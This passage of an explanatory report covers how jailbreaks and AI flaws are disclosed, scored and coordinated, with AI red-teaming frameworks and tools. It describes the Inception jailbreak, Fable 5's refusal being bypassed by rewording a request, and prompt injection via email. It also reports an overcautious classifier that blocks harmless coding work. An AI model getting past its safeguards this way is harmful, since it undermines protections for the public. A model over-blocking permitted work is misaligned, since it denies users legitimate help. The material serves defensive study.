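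Of the rules borrowed from software bug bounties, the one about duplicates has worked worst for AI models. In software, two reports describe the same vulnerability if one change to the code fixes both. Two jailbreaks may use the same idea in different words, or different ideas that exploit the same weakness, and nobody can tell which by reading the model's code. A company that pays for every rewording will receive hundreds, but if it pays only for new ideas, it must decide what counts as new, and hunters can't check its decision. Awarding a prize to the first person who gets the model to answer every question on a list avoids the problem, but anyone who later finds a different jailbreak has much less reason to report it.

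## How are flaws in AI models reported, coordinated and graded?

A bounty program connects one finder with one company. The security profession also has shared institutions for flaws that affect many companies, and a common way to name flaws and rate their severity. These institutions handle flaws in the software around AI models much as they handle other software flaws, but they are poorly suited to jailbreaks. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the severity of one jailbreak, and a widely used model went offline for nineteen days.

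### Numbers, scores and coordinators

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, is a public catalog of security flaws that the nonprofit MITRE started in 1999. Each entry has a number, so a researcher, a software maker and a hospital's IT department know they are discussing the same flaw. Hundreds of organizations are authorized to issue the numbers, and large software companies usually issue them for their own products.

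The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions, such as whether someone can attack over the internet, how difficult the attack is and whether the victim has to do anything. Other questions cover whether the attack can leak secrets, alter data or stop the system from working. A formula turns the answers into a number. Log4Shell, a 2021 vulnerability in a logging component used by a huge number of programs, scored 10.

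The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University was founded in 1988 with US government funding, in response to that year's internet worm. If a flaw affects several companies, or a company ignores the person who found it, CERT/CC contacts the companies and passes on the details. It normally publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not there is a fix.

This system suits many flaws in AI products because they are ordinary software flaws. In November 2026, researchers at Alt Security, a security firm, described dozens of vulnerabilities in tools built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that fixes existed for the five vulnerabilities the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported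 privately were still unfixed, so a well-established process evidently doesn't ensure that companies act quickly.

Some prompt injections also fit the scoring system for software flaws. In June 2025 Microsoft issued a CVE number for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let an outsider obtain a company's internal data by sending a malicious email. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10. The scoring questions applied because the flaw put confidential data at risk.

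The scoring formula's three questions about damage make much less sense for a jailbreak. If someone talks a chatbot into giving a drug recipe, no private files have leaked, nobody has altered any data and the service is still running. A strict scorer would answer "none" to all three questions, and the formula would return zero however dangerous the recipe was.

A CVE number is also less useful for a jailbreak. Customers mainly use CVE numbers to find out which version of a product to replace, and people who use a chatbot over the internet have nothing to replace. A number could still help people who run a downloadable model on their own computers or have built a product on another company's model.

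### Two jailbreaks and eight services

CERT/CC handled reports of two jailbreaks. Its note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), credits David Kuszmar with reporting one, called Inception, which relied on a fictional scenario. Jacob Liddle reported the other. Inception worked with almost the same wording on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and Liddle's worked on seven of the eight. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity on its own but thought that a weakness shared by so many systems raised the risk. The note has no CVE number or CVSS score.

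The timetable followed security practice. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and DeepSeek on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X, whose chatbot is Grok, on April 8. It published on April 25, seven weeks after notifying most of the companies and seventeen days after notifying X.

DeepSeek was the only company with a statement in the note. The reported example seemed to show the chatbot revealing internal settings, but DeepSeek replied that the model had made them up. It therefore called the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability," though it promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC's table accordingly marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" by Inception, even though the text above it lists DeepSeek among the affected services.

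Both entries are defensible, because the jailbreak worked but did not expose anything secret. CERT/CC's form was designed for software and has no entry for a company that agrees a behavior happened but denies that it is a vulnerability.

CERT/CC marked the other six companies "Unknown" because it had received no statement from them. It also wrote that various unnamed companies had made statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. A reader therefore can't tell which services were safe by the end of April. CERT/CC also published the note in a machine-readable format, but security scanners could do little with it because it listed services without version numbers and there was no patch to look for.

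### When is a jailbreak "resolved"?

Kuszmar later described his work in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In that article, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), he called for slower deployment of AI, more openness from companies and large-scale research into the safety of language models. According to a Greek news report, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), he had found seven kinds of jailbreak, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved."

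A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, 2026, Kuszmar tried Inception on Claude again and found that the same prompts still worked. He also complained that Anthropic had not answered his messages. He thought even a crude blacklist should have stopped prompts the company already had.

This is one researcher's test, and it doesn't show what went wrong. Anthropic replaced its models several times between April 2025 and November 2026, so the fix may have worked on the Claude of the time but not carried over to a later one. The "resolved" label may also have been premature. Software companies guard against losing fixes by testing for each repaired bug before every release. AI developers could do the same with reported jailbreaks, which are usually only a few paragraphs of text, although a passing test would show only that the old wording no longer works.

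CERT/CC's note could not settle the matter either. In software, "resolved" normally refers to a numbered version that anyone can install and check. Kuszmar's complaint would be much easier to judge if Anthropic had stated which model it had fixed and how often the jailbreak worked before and after the fix.

### Two attempts at a better report

DeepSeek's reply also raised the question of who decides whether a behavior is a flaw. Organizers at the DEF CON hacker conference had tried one answer in August 2024, a year after the White House's public contest there. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Participants backed their claims with evaluations, which are sets of test prompts, instead of a single striking conversation. A panel from OLMo's safety program judged the reports and paid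 cash to people who showed that the model's public documentation needed to change to clarify the model's purpose, capabilities or dangers.

Under this arrangement, a flaw is a gap between what a developer has told the public about a model and what the model does. It can involve bias or bad advice as well as jailbreaks, and the developer and the finder have a written text to argue about. But a developer who promises little will have few flaws by this definition. A developer can also resolve a flaw by correcting the documentation without changing the model, which may be reasonable for a research model like OLMo but would be a poor response to a chatbot that helps people make weapons.

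*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a fuller system. Finders would submit a standard report that identifies the system and its version, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Companies would publish rules of engagement, accept reports about a wide range of flaws and offer legal protection to people who follow the rules. A coordination center would pass each report to everyone it concerns, including other developers and companies that have built products on the affected model.

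The proposal drew on experts in software security, machine learning, law and social science. Its best argument is that the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Someone who finds one currently has to report it to each company separately, under different terms, and some companies have no channel for such reports.

A center for AI flaws would have to guard its files carefully, because they would contain working jailbreaks, many of which no company could fully fix. It would also have no more power than CERT/CC to make a company respond. The standard report, however, needs no new institution, and its absence caused trouble in June 2026.

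### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the administration panicked after a call from Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and amid concerns about Chinese access to Mythos.

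On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic explains that it suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

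The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations on June 26. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

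According to CNAS, the government acted after Anthropic declined to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access to the model. Officials said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and objected that it had received only "verbal evidence." The government relied on the reporter's reputation, while Anthropic wanted evidence it could test. A written report with prompts, model settings and the number of attempts would have given both sides the same evidence to assess before the model went offline.

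### What had Amazon's researchers found?

Katie Moussouris gave the most detailed account by an outsider. She coauthored the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and now runs Luta Security. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes the document Anthropic showed her as a third-party research paper. The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, instead calls it the White House's report and adds that Anthropic was not paying her.

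The researchers asked three Claude models to review code for security issues, using open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and after several manual steps they had scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris denied that this was a bypass, arguing that defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day.

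Two weeks later, Anthropic published an account less favorable to its model, accepting that the researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards and that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Sources familiar with Amazon's concerns also told Axios that these centered on "proofs of concept," which demonstrate that a vulnerability is real.

These accounts may describe the same files. A script that tests whether a repair holds often has to attempt the attack, so one person can call it a patch test and another an exploit. Moussouris is probably right that the result posed little danger, but "not a bypass" goes too far. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems, then found them when the researchers reworded the request, so they did get past a safeguard. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have put a safeguard there.

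The best evidence on the danger comes from Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. All of them could write the same demonstration, and many, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but nearly 150 security leaders had already signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. The signatories, organized by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, argued that other models, some of them Chinese, could do the same things, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The Commerce Department had not restricted OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help with finding and patching vulnerabilities.

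On June 12 officials did not have that comparison. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, so could US adversaries. The company's own testing gave them some reason to worry. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The officials' reasoning was weak in assuming that anyone who got past the safeguards would gain something unavailable elsewhere.

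Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, accepted that restrictions on exporting AI models might sometimes be justified. He told CyberScoop that such decisions needed "a transparent, risk-based process with clear rules and consistent standards," and wanted Congress to create one. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility toward Anthropic had influenced the order. According to Axios, the administration responded to Moussouris's assessment by casting her as a "radical Democrat," which suggests that politics played some part in the dispute.

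### The price of the fix

To get its models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

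The 99% figure applies to one technique. It doesn't measure how often a different wording would work, and the original bypass was largely a change of wording.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and sends them to the older model Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she called the effect "friendly fire" and argued that every American developer now felt pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid export controls. Most organizations that need security help will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can use foreign and downloadable models. She gave no figure for how much work the classifier had disrupted, and Anthropic has not published one.

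Anthropic's own rules show why the line is hard to draw. In a post soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic sorted security work into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as penetration testing, developing exploits and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. The classifiers block these until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users.
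- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large share as a safety margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, which the classifiers should leave alone.

The benign group includes fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities, which is close to what Amazon's researchers asked for. A model that fixes code has to work out what is wrong with it, so a harmless request can produce the same information as one Anthropic wants to block. Red-teaming and bug bounty hunting are in the high-risk group, so the security profession, which supplied AI companies with their testing methods, can't use Fable 5 for much of its own work.

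### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
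- **Breadth** measures how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get 0.

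The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. The assessor may raise this level but not lower it, for instance when the jailbreak has already revealed a serious unknown vulnerability in widely used software or when no fix is in sight. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other properties.

Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell. If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to discover the vulnerability when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would give an attacker nothing new and would rate CJS-0, even though the model would have done the same thing in both cases.

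Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10 because that score describes the vulnerability itself. CVSS has optional adjustments for changing circumstances, but the number people usually quote leaves them out. A CJS level, by contrast, can change with circumstances, so it means little without a date.

CNAS published four axes for grading jailbreaks on June 26, a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale. The two proposals overlap, but CNAS considers how long a jailbreak keeps working during an interaction, from a single question to an extended task by an agent.

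| | CVSS | Anthropic's draft scale | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Software vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that could help hackers | Jailbreaks in any field |
| What raises the rating | Easy attacks that expose, alter or disable data and systems | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability | Universality, depth of interaction, dangerous output and spread |
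| Role of existing tools | None in the basic score | No gain over them means level zero | They lower the rating for dangerous output |
| Who does the rating | Usually the software's maker or a public database | The draft names no independent assessor | CAISI and the National Security Agency |

### Does the scale work?

The Amazon report is a good first test of the scale. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability and would be rated CJS-0, the lowest level, unless the assessor raised it. Yet this jailbreak has had the largest consequences of any so far. The low rating counts in the scale's favor if the government overreacted, as most of the security experts who commented thought. But the whole rating depends on how much capability the jailbreak added, which is the hardest question for an outsider to check.

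To measure how much a model adds beyond what other models can do, someone has to run the same task on many of them and judge the results. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with eight models for the Amazon report. A lone researcher may not have the money or access to do that, and a developer who does the work has a reason to find that the gain was small. The result also depends on the test setup. A weak model may confirm a vulnerability when someone points it to the right file, yet never find it in a million lines of code. Anthropic's scale partly accounts for this by counting output that an expert has to sift for errors as a smaller gain, but the published draft doesn't specify how much help the comparison models may receive.

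CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from different companies. That would remove the developer's conflict of interest. But CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the export controls, so a developer in Anthropic's position might also doubt its independence. Software has a smaller version of this problem because companies often score their own vulnerabilities, but outsiders can usually check a CVSS score by reading the answers used to calculate it.

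Measuring against other tools also makes one company's rating depend on its competitors. If a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, similar jailbreaks of Fable 5 would be rated less serious, even though the total danger has gone up. This is the right result for deciding whether to take Fable 5 offline, since an attacker could use the rival's model instead. But it is a poor guide to whether the industry as a whole is safe, because each developer could truthfully say that attackers can get the same help from other companies' models.

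The discoverability axis makes a jailbreak's rating depend partly on what the finder does. Pliny's decision in July 2026 to withhold a jailbreak would have lowered its rating, and publishing it would have raised the rating to match the greater risk. That is sensible for deciding how fast to respond, but a bounty that paid strictly by CJS level would perversely pay less to people who kept their findings confidential.

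The scale covers only hacking, and some of its choices would be wrong for other risks. It gives its highest marks for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts, but with biological weapons, one of the main fears is help for novices. A jailbreak that brought thousands of novices up to the level of a competent graduate student in biology would matter a great deal, yet it could score low on this measure. The scale also doesn't cover hijacked assistants, bias or harmful advice to a vulnerable person.

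The word "universal" also still lacks an agreed meaning. Anthropic uses it for a jailbreak that unblocks a whole class of harmful behavior, while CNAS uses it for one that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. A developer can therefore report no universal jailbreaks while a tester using a different definition reports several.

### Who should receive the reports?

Anthropic published the scale as a draft and asked for criticism. It named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in developing the scale, though helping to develop it does not commit them to using it. CVSS became useful because software makers, scanners and customers all used the same score. Jailbreak ratings will not be shared in this way until several developers rate jailbreaks of their own models on one scale and publish the results.

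Anthropic promised to start countermeasures at once for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that criminals were already using to cripple a power grid or a banking system. It also said it would set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, share news of significant jailbreaks with the government, and let officials test new models and safeguards before release. It did not promise to alert rival developers whose models might have the same weakness, a task that CERT/CC attempted in 2025 and that Longpre and colleagues wanted a center to perform.

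A government body may take on part of this role. An executive order of June 2, 2026, a week before Fable 5's release, provided for a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic agreed to take part. Axios expected the clearinghouse to sort reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections. When the White House launched it in July, Moussouris described its work as coordinating scans, validating findings and prioritizing repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure. That work covers ordinary software vulnerabilities, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may still have nowhere obvious to report it.

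CNAS also wants the process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency to authorize public disclosure of jailbreaks. If finders needed that permission, it would be a sharp break with security practice. CERT/CC can advise a researcher to wait but can't forbid publication, and a software maker that ignores a report knows that the flaw will become public anyway. After Anthropic marked a jailbreak as resolved, Kuszmar could press the company further only by complaining in a magazine. There is a good case for withholding a working method of getting weapons advice from a chatbot, but an agency could insist on that and still let the finder announce that a flaw exists, which company's model has it and how long the company has known.

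## Do AI red-teamers share methods and tools?

AI red-teamers share a growing vocabulary and several free tools, but they don't yet measure results in a way that lets a client compare two testers. A company that hires a different firm each year needs to know whether a better result means its product is safer or the new firm is less skilled at finding problems. Shared methods also let newcomers learn the job from a manual, without having to find a willing teacher.

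Security testers have shared methods and tools for decades. Since the early 2000s, published manuals have explained how to run a test from the first agreement to the final report. Nmap, a free program released in 1997, identifies the computers and services on a network by sending messages and analyzing the replies. Metasploit, released in 2003, collects working attacks so that testers can check a system for known vulnerabilities without writing each attack themselves.

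AI red-teaming started without the security profession's shared methods and tools. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of the most serious risks to websites, set up a working group to write guidelines. In its June 2024 draft, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative*, the group admitted that the practice was "still a black art."

### What the main frameworks cover

Three organizations publish most of the common reference material. MITRE catalogs attackers' methods, OWASP ranks problems in products built on language models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, advises organizations on managing the risks.

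MITRE's catalog, ATLAS, follows the model of ATT&CK, its older catalog of hackers' techniques. It groups techniques by tactic, the attacker's goal at that stage, such as getting in or stealing data. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE had also begun to grade techniques by the evidence behind them. "Feasible," for example, means that a technique has worked in a research setting. A red team with only a week can use the grades to try well-documented attacks before speculative ones.

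Companies including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare have helped MITRE expand its ATLAS catalog since 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from that project. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. Investigators can also use it to study real attacks. MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous supervision, and identified the techniques attackers depended on most. Blocking one of those techniques may stop several attacks.

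OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications lists risks for people who build or buy products. In the 2026 edition, prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency," which means giving an AI system more power than its job requires. Poisoned training data and misinformation rank lower, according to SC Media. Earlier editions relied on expert opinion. For this one, OWASP (2026) checked the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents, and a contributor said the two matched most clearly on excessive agency. This is stronger evidence than opinion alone, although incident records leave out attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

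In January 2025 OWASP published a red-teaming guide that divided the work into testing the model, how a company has built it into a product, the surrounding infrastructure, and behavior in use. A more practical manual followed in July 2026. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, it describes eight phases, from planning to repairs. Many of the contributors sell testing services, and the manual's appendix features NeuralTrust's jailbreak technique, so the choice of examples may partly reflect what vendors want to promote.

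NIST has published a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of training or use at which they occur. In their paper on the testing tool *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) consider the taxonomy more useful for analyzing risk than for testing a model. NIST also has a guide to managing the risks of generative AI. According to Resilient Cyber, OWASP used it to structure its own red-teaming guide, in which it asks testers to consider where a risk comes from and when in a system's life it arises.

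OWASP cross-references its 2026 list to NIST's guidance and ATLAS, so a tester can report a finding under one scheme and a client can look it up in another.

### How the tools work

Most open tools for AI red-teaming have the same four parts: one that generates attack prompts, one that sends them to the target, a scorer that determines whether each answer counts as a failure, and one that writes a report.

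The best-known scanner is garak, the Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. Its creators include Leon Derczynski and Nanna Inie, who interviewed early jailbreakers in 2022 and 2023. Those jailbreakers had learned mainly from Twitter and Discord, which made their work hard for others to repeat. Garak puts some of these informally shared techniques into software, including the DAN prompts that spread on Reddit.

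Garak's creators modeled it on Nmap. A *probe* can send the target thousands of prompts designed to trigger one kind of failure, and a *detector* examines the answers. The tool can also vary the prompts, for instance by paraphrasing them. It saves every prompt and answer in a log and summarizes the results on a web page.

Some detectors are more reliable than others. One test checks whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist, which is dangerous because an attacker could publish malware under those names. The detector looks up each name in a public index, so the result is rarely in doubt. The detector for DAN prompts looks for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken" in the answer, but a model could use such a phrase and then give useless information, or give harmful information without using one.

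Users can group garak's results by the OWASP list or another scheme, and the choice affects which problems stand out in the summary. Derczynski and colleagues therefore advise users to choose the scheme that suits their product.

Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) suits longer attacks. *PyRIT* (2024) describes an "orchestrator" that can reword a prompt and send it once, or have one AI model hold a conversation with the target and adjust its approach after each reply. Either a fixed rule or another AI model can score the replies, with a yes or no, a number on a scale or a category. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) found that PyRIT also explains its scoring decisions, which helps a person check them, but that garak had the wider range of ready-made attacks.

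Inspect, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs tests on many kinds of AI system, but the red team has to supply the questions and often some code. Every participant used it at the 2024 DEF CON contest, where hackers tested the open model OLMo.

These tools have users well beyond the companies that built them. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, September 2026) teaches customers of the software company Red Hat to scan a chatbot on their own hardware. The tutorial is written for readers who have never heard the word "jailbroken." Researchers also adapt the tool. *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (2025) changes garak's probes to build a new measure of risk. The chip company NVIDIA develops garak, which needs a steady maintainer because stored attacks go out of date. Many other tools have no active developer, according to CSET.

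CSET surveyed 23 resources, 18 of which could run tests directly. More than half of the testing tools used an AI model to judge answers, and none had a built-in way for people to score them. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the AI judges were, so a newcomer can get a precise-looking score without knowing whether to trust it.

### One assignment, two teams

Suppose a bank gives its staff an AI assistant that can read and send email and look up customer files. The bank hires two competent red teams to test identical copies of it.

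The work begins with the rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues say the client should define the scope, the likely attackers and the kind of report it wants, and give the testers legal protection, while the testers should advise on the rules and then stay within them. The bank fills its two copies with invented customers and tells the teams to stop if they reach a live system. The first team takes "the assistant" to mean the model and the emails it handles. The second also tests the software that connects the assistant to the customer files, so only it can find an ordinary software vulnerability there.

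Each team then writes a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can access and what harm would follow. CSET compares this to testing a bank's vault, where a bank worried about burglars might give its testers lockpicks and one worried about con artists might give them personnel files. The first team imagines an outsider who hides instructions in an email, and the second imagines a dishonest employee who asks the assistant for files they shouldn't see. Both are plausible, but they lead to different attacks. Suppose the bank notices the difference and asks both teams to focus on the outsider.

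The teams now plan their attempts. OWASP's manual recommends studying the target first, for example by guessing from its refusals which company's model it uses. The first team runs 500 hidden instructions from a standard collection, once each. The second lists 40 things an outsider might want, such as a particular customer's balance, and tries 25 times to get each one.

The two teams can also score the same attempt differently. In one attempt, the assistant drafts an email to the attacker containing a customer's balance, but the bank's software requires an employee to approve the message before it goes out. The first team records a failed attack because no data left the bank, while the second records a success because a busy employee might approve the message without reading it.

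If the bank settles that difference too, and every attempt by either team has a 3% chance of success against identical assistants, the first team will correctly report a success rate of about 3%. The second will correctly report about 53%, because it counts a goal as achieved if any of its 25 attempts works.

A good report would give the bank enough detail to see this, including the prompts, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and a severity rating for each finding. It would also state what the team did not test, because OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* treats gaps in coverage as findings. OWASP's manual also calls for testers to turn each successful attack into a check that the client can rerun whenever the product changes.

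### Why success rates are hard to compare

Published research sometimes compares jailbreak success rates that were measured differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) examines a well-known study in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The older method got one answer per request, while the new one got 392 and was scored on the most harmful-looking answer. A method with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers 98% of the time. The paper compares this to judging two medical treatments by counting two-year survivors of one and three-year survivors of the other.

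They also tested how much repetition can achieve alone. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 with no jailbreak, turned up the model's randomness, and collected 50 answers to each. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best scored 88% and many scored below 60%. The judges differed, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but a new jailbreak should clearly have to beat plain repetition before anyone calls it effective.

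Part of that 83% probably came from the choice of requests. Some of the 160 weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. Yet the earlier study had treated a success rate above 80% in this category as evidence that OpenAI's models were breaking the company's policy.

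The judge can also make equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models actually succeed half the time, and the judge labels about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured success rate is 60% for one model and 46% for the other. This can happen if the judge more readily labels the first model's answers harmful, wrongly flagging 30% of its harmless answers but only 16% of the second's. Researchers have found such biases in real judges. Two judges often labeled one of Claude 2.1's safe responses harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

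Companies also sometimes update a chatbot from one day to the next, as Derczynski and colleagues note, so two teams that test it a month apart may be testing different models under the same name.

Comparisons by a single team are more trustworthy. For example, Gray Swan's chemical weapons figures for Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra both measure single attempts. A judge that misreads one model's style could still distort the comparison, so Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to publish the judge's error rates for each model. They also want testers to define success and check that the questions are harmful before counting results.

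Many red-team assignments don't need an attack success rate. If a bank wants to know whether an outsider can get a customer's file, one confirmed leak is enough to show that one can. Rates matter when a company wants to show that a new version is safer than the last one, or when a buyer is choosing between two products.

### How mature is the practice?

The review of published papers that Sinha and colleagues cite suggests that AI red-teaming skips much of a normal security test. The AI papers left out the opening stages, vulnerability analysis, and attacks on ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues also complain that most open tools for AI red-teaming are research code that nobody maintains regularly, and that they test the model but not the software around it.

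Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, however, because academics publish new attacks and would rarely describe the contracts they signed before testing. Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by January 2025, and it examined whole systems. In one video-processing product, the weakness was an outdated piece of ordinary software. The team's advice included starting from what a product can do and where people use it, trying simple attacks before elaborate ones, and using automation to cover more ground while keeping human judgment. This was a well-funded team describing its own work, so its account shows what is possible more than what is typical.

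At DEF CON 2024, CSET (2024) found that most people in AI used "red-teaming" to mean attacking a language model with prompts. The contest there was still more rigorous than the White House's event a year earlier, because participants had to prove that their prompts were statistically likely to cause a failure.

Academic critics warned the same year that companies and officials who offered red-teaming as the answer to every AI risk were close to practicing "security theater," measures that look protective but add little protection. They had found that exercises called red-teaming differed widely in what the testers attacked, who did the testing and what counted as success. Majumdar, who helped create the red-teaming tool garak, and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that red-teaming is only a small part of the testing an AI system needs.

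The criticism of inconsistent methods is weaker now than it was in 2024. Testers have a detailed manual, a much larger catalog of attacks and a list of risks that OWASP has checked against real incidents. Organizations still divide up the process differently, though the work is probably similar. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes four steps and says there is no single formula. AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has three steps, and OWASP's manual has eight. A more important weakness is that nobody has to follow any of these methods. In security, the payment card industry requires companies that handle card data to have penetration tests that follow an accepted method, so testers have a strong reason to learn one.

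Buyers of AI red-teaming mostly have to enforce standards themselves, and OWASP has written criteria to help them. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* lists warning signs, including stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage and scores that the vendor can't explain. Good vendors have people confirm serious findings and keep logs that let a client replay an attack step by step. Free tools have made these checks more necessary, because a firm with little expertise can now run a scanner and sell the output under its own logo as a red-team report.

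## Are credentials and codes of ethics emerging?

Credentials for AI red-teamers are emerging quickly, but codes of ethics are lagging. Most of the big issuers of security certificates now offer an AI certificate or are preparing one, and clients who can't judge a red-team report can ask what qualifications the testers hold. AI companies have also begun to vet security professionals before giving them models with fewer safeguards, and for many testers that approval may matter more than any exam.

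### The new certificates

Two well-known security certificates serve different purposes. Candidates for the CISSP answer questions on eight subjects, from risk management to network design, and need five years of experience, so the certificate suits managers and helps recruiters sort applicants. The OSCP, from the training company OffSec, tests whether candidates can break into computer systems. They get about a day to attack a set of machines and another day to write the report.

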